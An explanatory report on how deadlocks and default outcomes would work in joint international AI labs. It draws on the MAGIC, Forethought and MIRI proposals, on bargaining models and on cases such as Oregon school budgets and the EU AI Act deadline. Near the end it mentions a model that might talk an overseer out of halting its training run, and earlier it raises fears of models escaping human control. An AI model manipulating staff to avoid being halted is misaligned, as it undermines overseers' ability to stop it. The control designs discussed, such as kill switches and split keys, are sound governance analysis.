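# Deadlock and default outcomes in joint international AI development

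## What counts as a deadlock in a joint AI lab?

A joint AI lab is an organisation through which several governments would develop advanced artificial intelligence together. They would share the costs, computers and results, and would have to decide jointly what to build, how much to spend and when to release a finished system. They will sometimes fail to agree. Their founding agreement may contain a procedure for breaking the deadlock. If it doesn't, or if the procedure fails, a default outcome takes effect without any further agreement. Training may continue or stop, or the members may dissolve the venture.

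No joint AI lab was operating in early December 2026, but one was being set up. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's press release *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews, in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), reported that the lab will be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper, in *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, put the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. No one has yet seen governments disagree over a training run in a lab they own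 together, so predictions about such a dispute have to rely on proposals and other kinds of joint venture.

### The proposals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the work people can do.) Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block large training runs on their territory, and would restrict the supply of specialised chips to countries that did not join. Researchers at the facility would begin with models about as capable as the largest of that time and try to make them provably safe before moving to stronger ones. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

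That is a cautious default of sorts. But somebody has to judge whether a proof of safety is good enough, and the proposal has no voting rule. If American delegates accepted the proof and Chinese delegates did not, nothing in the proposal would determine whether the builders stop. Hausenloy and colleagues offered MAGIC as one positive vision and deliberately set aside its political feasibility.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a more concrete plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including the UK, Japan and the Netherlands, and would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need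 a simple majority, while a list of major ones would need two thirds. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this is meant to give the other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions, so that the project is less likely to get stuck. Forethought presents this as work in progress that it does not plan to pursue, and the plan's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

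Most official interest in late 2026 has been in overseeing AI that companies build. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" of shared safeguards (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Neither initiative would have governments build a model together.

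### Training runs, checkpoints and weights

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. During a training run, thousands of chips feed the model examples or tasks, measure how far its answers fall short and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Computing power is the capacity to do this arithmetic, and the size of a run is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of operations it takes. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a ban on training runs outside the joint lab above 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought's draft treaty would require members to ask permission for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold a thousand times as high.

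The European Commission (2025) has announced AI "gigafactories", shared computing sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If every chip sustains a round 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take such a site 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. The run would pass the 2023 threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

Members could fall out halfway through a four-month training run. Stopping need not ruin the run technically, because engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and whatever else the training program needs to continue. If a chip fails or a minister orders a halt, the engineers can later resume from the last checkpoint. They lose the work done since that save, the lab keeps paying for idle machines during the halt, and its competitors may not wait.

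Copying is harder to reverse than pausing. The weights of even a very large model fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. If the members fall out, they may all leave with the complete weights, which they couldn't do with a shared satellite, and none of them can easily prove to the others that it has deleted its copy. Forethought's plan tries to prevent this, but only "if technically feasible", by encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

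### Deadlock, delay, defeat and breach

A deadlock exists when the members need a decision, their voting rule cannot produce one, and no member will move.

How often a vote fails to produce a decision depends on the size of the majority required. Suppose every member votes yes or no, and either side needs a share *q* of the votes to carry its own motion. If the yes side has a share *y*, it wins when *y* ≥ *q*, and the no side can carry the opposite motion when 1 − *y* ≥ *q*. Both motions fail when 1 − *q* < *y* < *q*. With a two-thirds requirement, this happens when the yes share is between one third and two thirds. Under unanimity, it happens whenever members disagree. Under a simple majority, it happens only in an exact tie. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes under the Intelsat plan, so ordinary questions could not deadlock because the United States would decide them.

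The definition leaves out several situations that look similar. One is when a member loses a vote. If a large majority votes down a proposal to publish a model, the model stays unpublished and the question is settled, even if the losing side dislikes the result. A rejected budget is different, because the lab still needs a budget.

It can be hard to tell a defeat from a deadlock. Suppose 60 per cent of the votes favour releasing a model, but the rules require two thirds. The minority will regard this as a defeat and the majority as a deadlock. The model stays unreleased either way, but the distinction matters if the founding agreement sends deadlocks to a mediator or tribunal and offers nothing to members who lose a vote. The drafters have to choose whether a failed motion to release counts as a decision against release or leaves the question open.

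Delay is disagreement that may resolve with time, as when a government wants to see one more set of test results or has an election in three weeks. From outside, it can be very hard to distinguish from deadlock. A government that never intends to agree can keep asking for more tests, and a government that would give way next month has good reason to swear today that it never will. Because nobody can observe whether "no member will move", an agreement can instead set a time-based rule, such as treating two failed votes thirty days apart as a deadlock, though this will sometimes mean declaring one too early.

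A breach occurs when a member breaks an existing rule, for example by withholding promised money, copying weights without permission or starting a forbidden training run at home. The lab doesn't have to decide what the rule should be, but enforcing it usually still requires a vote on whether the breach occurred and how to respond. Forethought's plan treats enforcement as a major decision that requires two thirds of the votes, so a breach there could quickly turn into a deadlock.

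### Which decisions can deadlock

Six decisions would come up in almost any joint AI lab. The table shows what would likely happen if the members could not make one of them and the founding agreement had no rule for the case.

| Decision | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|
| Passing the budget | Authority to spend runs out when the old budget ends |
| Starting a larger training run | The run does not start, unless an earlier approval arguably covers it; smaller runs go on |
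| Using a new model inside the lab | Staff who already have access may keep using it |
| Releasing a model | The model stays in the lab |
| Appointing a director | The post falls vacant, or a deputy or the outgoing director carries on |
| Renewing the agreement | The agreement ends on its expiry date |

The outcomes in the right-hand column favor governments with different aims. A government that wants to slow the lab down can do so by blocking the budget, while one that wants to keep using a powerful new model internally may be happy for the members to argue about it indefinitely.

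Internal use is the easiest item to overlook because it has no launch date and the public doesn't see it. But a model that writes code and designs experiments can help build its successor faster, so members may care about internal use as much as about release. A lab can release a model by letting customers send questions to it on the lab's own computers, which the lab can later stop, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot take back. Forethought lists deployment and the release of weights as separate major decisions.

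A training run may also need more than one decision. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted methods for aborting training at signs of dangerous capabilities, so members who agreed to start a run could later disagree over whether a worrying test result is such a sign. The agreement is also likely to come up for renewal at a bad time. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and its members would have to agree on a permanent one by 2045 or within five years of the development of AGI, whichever comes sooner. They might therefore be renegotiating their shares just when those shares had become enormously valuable.

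### What happens on Monday

The default outcome is whatever happens, under the rules or in practice, if the members reach no decision. Political scientists also call it the reversion point. A joint AI lab has three main possible defaults. Under continuation, work that the members have already authorised goes on. Under a freeze, training or some other named part of the work stops until they agree. Under dissolution, the venture ends and the members divide, sell or destroy its assets.

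A hypothetical lab has two members, A and B, with equal votes. A large training run is due to start on Monday. The Friday before, B asks for another month of safety tests and A refuses. Their agreement requires both members to approve "major decisions" and has no clause for a split vote.

If the two governments still disagree on Monday, the director may let the run start, reasoning that both approved the year's schedule in the spring. The default outcome is then continuation. A more cautious director may conclude that a disputed run lacks approval and tell the engineers to hold. This freezes training and leaves the chips idle, though the staff can still test older models. Or A, which hosts the data centre, may lose patience, copy the latest checkpoint and start the run as a national project, and B may respond by calling its scientists home and ending its payments. Little of the lab would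 then remain, even though nobody had voted to dissolve it.

So this lab had a default even though its founders never wrote one down. The director set it in two of the versions and the host government set it in the other, because they controlled the machines. Kill switches can shift that control. Forethought's plan would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, to guard against an American takeover. If B could use such a switch alone, it could impose a freeze during any disagreement, regardless of the votes.

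Writing the default down would help A and B only if they worded it carefully. If their agreement had said "in the absence of a decision, authorised work continues", A would cite the spring schedule to argue that the run was authorised work. B would answer that the clause covered only runs already under way, since a run that has not started cannot continue, and the dispute would still be unresolved on Monday morning.

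## How does the outcome of no agreement shape the bargaining?

When members A and B argue on Friday about Monday's training run, each weighs the other's offer against what it expects to happen on Monday without a deal. A member that finds that outcome acceptable has little reason to concede. Most of the theory comes from research on farm subsidies and public budgets.

### The joint-decision trap

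In the 1980s, the farm policy of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, was widely considered a failure. It guaranteed farmers high prices, so they produced more than they could sell. Citizens paid more for food and also paid for the surplus to be bought, stored and disposed of. Yet the member governments neither scrapped the policy nor fixed it. Scharpf (1988) argued in *The Joint-Decision Trap* that this was because national governments made the Community's central decisions themselves and had to agree unanimously or nearly so.

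The effect of unanimity, or of any other voting rule, depends on what applies when agreement fails. The political economist Elinor Ostrom made this point in 1984, and Scharpf later took it up. The usual defence of unanimity is respectable: a decision that needs everyone's consent should leave nobody worse off. But it assumes that without an agreement there is no common policy and everyone remains free to act alone.

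While governments are still deciding whether to set up a joint system, one with nothing to gain can stay out or ask for payment to join, so the founding bargain probably benefits everyone who signs it. Once the system is running and leaving is difficult, a failure to agree means that the existing policy continues. A single member that still prefers that policy can keep it in force, even as circumstances change and it suits them less and less. The members may also have given up the right to deal with the problem at home. A common market, for instance, has to forbid many national measures, even where its members can't agree on a common one.

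A joint AI lab could go through the same change. Before the lab exists, a government that dislikes the terms can keep its own AI programme. Under a plan like MAGIC, which would outlaw large training runs outside the lab, a member that later disliked the lab's policy could neither change it alone nor lawfully pursue a different one.

Existing policy also sets a floor for later bargains. Scharpf and his colleagues studied programmes that the West German federal government and the states planned and financed together. When these governments could not share new money equally, they tended to follow an unwritten rule that the relative losers must still receive at least as much as before. When areas of declining industry needed help in the 1970s, the federal government had to add new funds because the regions already receiving aid would not accept less.

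Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, describe how the least enthusiastic member can block a measure before it is adopted, but the most enthusiastic member can block its repeal afterwards if the default is that it stays in force. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member could keep them there by vetoing their removal. Likewise, the most cautious government in a joint AI lab could stop the members from authorising an open-ended training programme. But if it consented once, and the default was continuation, the most ambitious government could keep the programme going.

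### What a proposer can get

Scharpf's argument explains why an old policy survives, but it doesn't predict what a new agreement would look like. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) presents a model that does, now called the agenda-setter model. One side makes an offer, and the other can only accept or reject it. If the second side rejects the offer, the default takes effect.

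Suppose A and B are deciding how much training to do next year, measured in units of computing time. A makes the offer and wants 10 units. B's ideal is 4, and it dislikes equal distances from 4 equally, so 2 units and 6 units are just as bad for B. If the default is *d*, B accepts an offer *x* whenever

|*x* − 4| ≤ |*d* − 4|,

assuming that it says yes when it is indifferent. With a default of 0, B is 4 units from its ideal if talks fail, so it accepts anything up to 8, and A asks for 8. With a default of 3, B accepts up to 5. With a default of 4, B already has what it wants and accepts only 4. With a default of 6, B would gladly cut training to anything between 2 and 6, but A wants more than 6 and makes no such offer. The outcome stays at 6.

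Who holds the power to propose matters a good deal. The last column below gives B that power and assumes that A, too, equally dislikes any two outcomes that are the same distance from its ideal.

| Default | Offers B would accept | Outcome if A proposes | Outcome if B proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 10 | 8 |

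A default that both members dislike strengthens whoever makes the offer. When A proposes, moving the default from 3 to 0 raises the outcome from 5 to 8, even though B's preferences haven't changed. This is a problem for cautious governments that see a freeze as protection. B wants less training than A, but a default of no training leads it to agree to twice the amount it thinks right. A freeze does protect a government that wants no training or one that writes the proposals.

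The table also shows the trap. Any default between 4 and 10 stays in place, whoever proposes, because every change would hurt one of the two members. If new safety findings lowered B's ideal from 4 to 1, a default of 6 would still hold. A member that likes the default can keep it by rejecting every other option, so with a default of 4, B gets its ideal without allies, arguments or negotiating skill.

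Controlling the order of votes can work much like the power to propose. Hovi and Sprinz consider two members who each have a plan and who both prefer either plan to the default. In the example above, suppose the default is 0 units, A's plan is 7 and B's is 4. If they vote on 7 first, B rejects it, knowing that A will then accept 4 rather than get nothing. If they vote on 4 first, A rejects it and B has to accept 7.

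When the default is low, a veto can therefore push the outcome down but not up. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, applied the model to annual US spending bills, which Congress proposes and the president can sign or veto. The default is usually a stopgap law that holds spending at or below last year's level. A president who wants to spend less than Congress can credibly threaten a veto and push the figure down, provided that two thirds of Congress would not override it. A president who wants to spend more cannot use the threat to raise the figure, because a veto would lower spending further. Data on 43 federal programmes and agencies after the Second World War fitted this prediction well. In a joint lab with a low default, a veto would similarly help a government that wanted less training than its partners, but not one that wanted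 more.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon's school districts fit the model's conditions unusually well. School officials proposed a budget, local voters accepted or rejected it, and the state constitution fixed the amount a district could spend if the vote failed. In many districts that amount was too low to run the schools. Officials could try again, up to a legal limit, but some districts ran out of approved money and closed their schools for months.

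Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed budget votes in 111 school districts in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback budget of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Where the fallback was just below that level, so that voters faced closed schools, officials proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than where it was just above, after allowing for differences in income, tax cost and family size. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few districts the estimate is rough, and its standard error implies a range from about 4 to 25 per cent.

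Some of the evidence fits less well. Voters rejected 42 of the 111 first proposals, though all would have passed narrowly if officials had known exactly what voters would accept. Officials didn't seem to learn much from defeat, since in 16 of the 42 districts they put the same figure to a second vote, and in three they raised it. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget, four of them only on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suspected that more parents voted as closure came nearer, and that some people who had voted no changed their minds.

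Voters also misjudged the default. They behaved as if almost none of the state aid to their district existed, though it averaged $229 per pupil, more than the $211 needed to stay open. Many of them therefore apparently gave way to a threat of closure that was weaker than they thought. Members of a joint lab could make the same mistake if, say, B believed that A would copy the weights and leave, even though A had no such plan. However, voters may have overlooked aid only in that period. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) found that large districts in Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas in the 1971 sample it had added to spending.

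The best evidence comes from a change in Oregon law. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for large budgets. The voters and the voting procedure stayed broadly the same, so the default very probably made the difference. Governments in a joint lab are better informed than the average Oregon voter and can make counter-offers, so we can infer little about the size of the effect there. But the result suggests that a default of continued funding would weaken whoever drafts the lab's budgets.

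### The disagreement point and the cost of waiting

Governments usually bargain over terms rather than face a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash analysed bargaining by starting from the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs that the two sides receive without a deal. Scharpf, who uses Nash's work, notes that neither side will accept less than its own payoff at that point. Nash showed that, under a few assumptions about fairness and consistency, the two sides should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

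When two members are dividing something like money, this means that each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left. Suppose a joint model is worth 100 to A and B together. Without a deal, A would get 40, because it hosts the data centre, and B would get 10. The remaining 50 is split equally, so A receives 65 and B receives 35. If B's payoff without a deal falls from 10 to 0, the split becomes 70 to 30. If both payoffs fall by 10 instead, the split stays at 65 to 35. Making the default worse for everyone by the same amount therefore increases the reward for agreeing without favouring either side, while a penalty that falls mostly on one member reduces that member's share. A member's prospects outside the lab therefore affect its share even if it never leaves.

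Nash's calculation leaves out time. A stalemate is a war of attrition when waiting hurts both sides and each hopes the other will give in first. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the model in the 1970s for animals contesting a resource, and the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen later used it to explain why governments delay budget reforms they know they need.

Suppose winning the dispute is worth *V* more than losing it, and each month of delay costs each side *c*. In the symmetric solution, each side concedes at a random time, at a rate of *c*/*V* per month, which keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The expected delay is *V*/(2*c*). If A and B are fighting over $100 million and idle chips cost each of them $10 million a month, each has roughly a one in ten chance of conceding in any month, and the dispute lasts five months on average. Each side then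 expects to spend $50 million on waiting, which equals the value of its even chance of winning $100 million.

In this version, both sides suffer equally from deadlock and know it. In the version Alesina and Drazen used, neither side knows how much the other is suffering, and the side that suffers more tends to give in first. The default determines which side that is. A freeze is worst for the member that is paying for the chips or is most worried about rival labs. If the work continues by default, the member that objects to it suffers. Similarly, according to data4democracy's *Why America's Government Shutdowns Exist and How to End Them*, the party that minds a US government shutdown less gains leverage.

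### Making the default unpleasant on purpose

To avoid wasteful delay, the members might agree in advance on a default so bad that nobody would let it happen. The US Congress tried this in 2011, when it told a committee of twelve, six from each party, to find at least $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts of about the same size, known as the sequester, would fall half on defence and half on other programmes. Republicans were supposed to dread the defence cuts and Democrats the rest.

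The committee gave up in November 2011. At the start of 2013, Congress delayed the cuts by two months. They took effect on 1 March and removed about $85 billion from that year's budget. In December 2013, Congress reduced the cuts for the next two years.

The threat of the sequester failed to produce an agreement. Drastic threats are often hard to believe. Kiewiet and McCubbins note that the congressional committee that drafts spending bills could threaten to give agencies no money at all, but its own members would rarely be willing to live with the result. The sequester partly solved that problem because its cuts were automatic. But the cuts still had to be worse for each party than the concessions the other party demanded. Many Republicans preferred the cuts to higher taxes, and many Democrats preferred them to a deal that cut social programmes without raising taxes. The cuts were also more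 than a year away when the negotiating committee failed, with a presidential election in between, and Congress could always rewrite the law.

A joint lab would have difficulty making a harsh default credible. Its members could agree that the engineers will delete the latest model checkpoint if there is no decision by June. But in June they could all agree to keep it, and if they expect to do that, the threat has little force. If keeping it requires unanimity, any member that secretly wants the checkpoint deleted can bring that about by refusing to agree.

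### The EU's August deadline

A more recent negotiation had a default that neither side wanted. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including some in medical devices and other regulated products. Those duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, which required both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit, to agree.

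By April the two institutions had agreed on the main point, which was to give stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those built into regulated products until August 2028. They still disagreed over whether AI in products such as toys and medical devices should fall mainly under the safety laws for those products, as Parliament wanted. Bracy (2026) reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that twelve hours of talks on 28 and 29 April ended without a deal. The two sides could in principle have passed the dates alone and left the rest for later, but they kept the package together, presumably because whichever side wanted concessions on products would have lost its leverage once the dates became law.

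The negotiators needed a deal before June to change the August date, because Parliament still had to vote, the Council had to approve and the EU had to publish the law, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). They reached one on 7 May, eight days after the talks collapsed. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

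There is good evidence that the 2 August date set the pace of the negotiations. In March, Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributed the tight timetable to "intense pressure" to finish before then. After the April talks failed, Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that they needed more time but still meant to finish before the high-risk rules applied. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* described adoption before that date as a priority for both institutions. However, the Council's presidency was already aiming for an agreed text in May before the April talks began, so the final rush may have changed the timing by only a few days.

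It's much harder to show that the date changed the terms. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) explains that the May deal allowed the EU to limit the AI Act where a product law contained similar AI requirements. That looks like a compromise that either side might have accepted without a deadline. Parliament had approved its opening position by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law (2026). It passed the final text by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Some members may have accepted a deal they disliked because time was short, but we can't tell their reasons from the vote totals.

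Like the default of 12 in the table, the old date lay outside what either institution wanted, so both gained from moving away from it. In the sequester talks, by contrast, many legislators preferred the default to the other party's terms. The EU negotiators had also settled the largest question before time ran short. In a joint AI lab, a deadline would probably help in a dispute over the details of a safety test that everyone wants. It would help much less if one government thought the training run should never happen.

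### Where the models stop

The agenda-setter model used here has one dimension, the amount of training. Real members could also bargain over the starting date, the safety tests and who gets access to the finished model. A might offer B's inspectors a permanent place in the data centre in return for 8 units of training, and the two could then agree to change a default that seemed fixed when they bargained over training alone. Hovi and Sprinz give a European example from the 1980s. Britain opposed a directive on pollution from large power plants and could veto it because the decision had to be unanimous. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only opponent left, and it then accepted the directive.

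Scharpf observed that such compensation breaks down when a loss affects national sovereignty or when nobody can predict its size. A government that worries the next model could escape human control fears a loss of this kind, and it's unclear what compensation would cover it.

The simple versions also assume that each side knows what the other wants. Oregon's failed votes show how often a proposer can misjudge this, even after years of putting proposals to the same electorate. Governments in a joint lab would have reasons to mislead each other. B's best reply to an offer of 8 may be to insist that its ideal is 1, and A can't observe B's cabinet discussions to check.

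Finally, the models assume that the default's value stays fixed while the members talk, but outside events can change it. The European farm policy went unreformed for several years because world food prices rose and the subsidies cost less than expected. Events could as easily make the default worse for members of a joint lab. If a rival company released a much stronger model during a dispute, a freeze that B was comfortable with in March might be unacceptable to it by April.

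## What do published plans say happens when members disagree?

In the bargaining models, everyone knows the default outcome. People drafting a real agreement have to specify one for each decision. So far, they have usually said what happens when a proposal fails, but less often what happens when members fail to agree on a decision the organisation cannot do without, such as its budget.

### MIRI's draft: no consensus, no change

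The most detailed draft would restrict AI development rather than create a joint lab. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone builds such a system with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented the draft as its example agreement in May. The treaty's governing body would face many of the same decisions as a joint lab.

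One proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. If its members could not agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". A staff agency under a Director-General would do the monitoring, and each council member could veto the agency's decisions.

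By default, existing rules generally stay in force when members disagree, so the effect of a deadlock depends on those rules. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP can start, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, so the run cannot start unless they agree. This applies in every member country, so a French laboratory would need both signatures even though France has no seat on the council.

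Once a run has started, it is less clear what happens when members disagree, because the outcome could depend on which decision a government vetoes. The agency can pause a run if it sees worrying capabilities, and keep it paused until it thinks the run is safe. But if each council member can veto the agency's decisions, the United States could presumably veto the pause, and training would continue. If nobody vetoed the pause and the agency later cleared the run, China could presumably veto the clearance, and training would stay paused.

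Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research immediately in an emergency, without asking the council. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so disagreement restores the looser limit. Scher and colleagues want the agency to move quickly while leaving each council member the final say.

This matters less for large runs. Suppose the Director-General cuts the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, China refuses to extend the cut, and the old ceiling returns. American inspectors can still refuse to sign for any run above 10²³. But they can't do this for runs that need no permission. If someone discovered a way to train with much less compute, and the Director-General responded by lowering the permission threshold from 10²² to 10²¹, runs between those two figures would no longer need approval after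 a lapse.

The drafters count consensus as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It also prevents the council from tightening them, and a fixed limit gets looser in practice as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Their treaty would ban most of the research behind this trend, and leaving the limit unchanged is a cautious default only while that ban works. They accept that some progress may be impossible to stop.

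### Disputes, money and withdrawal in the MIRI draft

A government that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accusing government can take the matter to the council, which can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. But no article requires a council member to recuse itself when it is accused. The United States and China could together rule against Brazil, but apparently neither could obtain a ruling against the other without the accused country's own vote. Surprise inspections of suspected sites also need consensus.

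Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries check compliance through their own intelligence agencies, since neither would rely on anyone else's word. They also let any member take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try sanctions and other peaceful measures, but it does not need the council's permission. The council reviews the action afterwards, but finding it excessive would again require consensus, so a council member that carried out the action could block the finding.

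If the council deadlocks in the most serious kind of dispute, the accuser decides for itself whether to attack. The plan sets short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling, but a council with two members, one of them the accused, may never issue one.

The council also adopts the budget and sets each member's contribution, but the draft provides no fallback if members cannot agree on these. Last year's budget might not continue. A new budget could count as a "proposed change", which would leave the old one in place, but an expired budget may leave no authority to spend, and the first budget has no predecessor. The council also appoints the Director-General for four years at a time, and the draft provides no acting head if the post is vacant. Only the Director-General can impose emergency limits, so nobody could impose them during a vacancy. In a budget deadlock, the ban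 on large runs would legally remain in force, but the agency that tracks the chips would run out of money, so a government that wanted weaker monitoring could get it by withholding consent to the budget.

The treaty has no end date. A member may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula borrowed from arms control, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and other members may still take protective action against it after it leaves. The drafters fear that if one country left to race ahead, others would follow, so they are trying to make leaving too unattractive for any member to use as a threat in bargaining. However, a great power determined to leave would probably keep its chips, and Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North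 Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention mutual kill switches as a stronger barrier but leave them out of the draft.

### The voting arithmetic of "Intelsat for AGI"

Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. Forethought's list of major decisions includes deployment, the release of weights, enforcement, the choice of company to develop the AI and constraints on the AI's values. The lab's own training runs and its budget are not on the list, so the United States could apparently decide those alone.

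The other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. Countries that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves receive 10 per cent, and later members can buy the remaining 23. The United States and the other eight founders together have 67 per cent, just above the two thirds (66.67 per cent) required. If the eight split their 15 points equally, which the plan does not specify, each has 1.875. Losing one of them would reduce the total to 65.125 per cent, and the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

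The United States could also release a model against the wishes of all eight founding allies, if holders outside the founding group can vote. It needs 14.67 points beyond its own 52, and those holders have 33.

The main text of the plan prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree. That means six of the nine, so any four can block a decision. If the smaller founders' votes were split equally, four of them would together hold 7.5 per cent of the votes. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits this requirement, although the appendix is supposed to spell out the same proposal. Under either version, the United States can block any major decision, because all the other members together have only 48 per cent of the votes.

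There is another gap in the count. Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent but get no votes, and the plan does not settle whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies hold *n* points and those points drop out, the American share of the vote becomes

52 / (100 − *n*).

The United States' share of votes reaches two thirds when companies buy 22 points. If they bought the full 23, the United States would have 67.5 per cent and could pass major decisions alone, unless the second test applied. The plan states that the United States gets 52 per cent of votes, which suggests that Forethought did not intend this, but a treaty would have to rule it out.

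### When the scaling policy is never agreed

If a vote to release a model fails, the model stays unreleased, but other major decisions have no obvious default. The draft treaty requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy" approved by two thirds of the votes. Such a policy lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a developer must have in place before going further. The draft has no provision for what happens if no policy gets two thirds of the votes.

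On one reading, development has to follow a policy, so it cannot begin until the members agree on one, and the most impatient member would have to make concessions. On the other reading, training runs are ordinary decisions, so the United States can start them while talks on the policy continue and would have little reason to accept a strict policy. The members might also disagree about which reading is correct, and the draft names no tribunal to decide. If interpretation is an ordinary decision, the United States wins, but if it is a form of enforcement, a reading needs a two-thirds majority.

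If any one founder could use the shared kill switches alone, continuing a run would in effect require unanimity, whatever the American majority had approved. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a milder variant because the United States might reject shared switches. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. A founder with 3 per cent of the chips could then remove only 3 per cent of the lab's computing power. The rest could carry on, so the default would be much closer to continuing than to a freeze.

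Restarting training could be harder than stopping it. Forethought suggests splitting control of the encrypted weights with Shamir's secret sharing. To let any six of nine founders unlock a key, a program picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to recover the key, but five leave every possible key open. If the lab needed the key to reload a checkpoint after a shutdown, one leader could halt training, but resuming it would take six founders.

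Forethought argues for limiting the allies' influence partly because the United States would be unlikely to join with less control. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first such project becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. The case for giving the allies any veto is that they would then need a way to oppose a member government that turned authoritarian. The plan's author has since become more doubtful that an international project is desirable at all.

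### A safety case before training resumes

The MAGIC proposal has no rule for deciding whether researchers have proved a model safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes one, but for a project run by the US government alone.

Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can have a training run halted at once. The request goes to one designated colleague, who stays away from the model while on duty so that the model cannot talk them out of halting the run. Within about an hour, the staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's internal compliance and risk teams. A few hours later, a credible threat would go to the Board, a panel of technical experts with legal authority over the project. Longer pauses need more senior approval.

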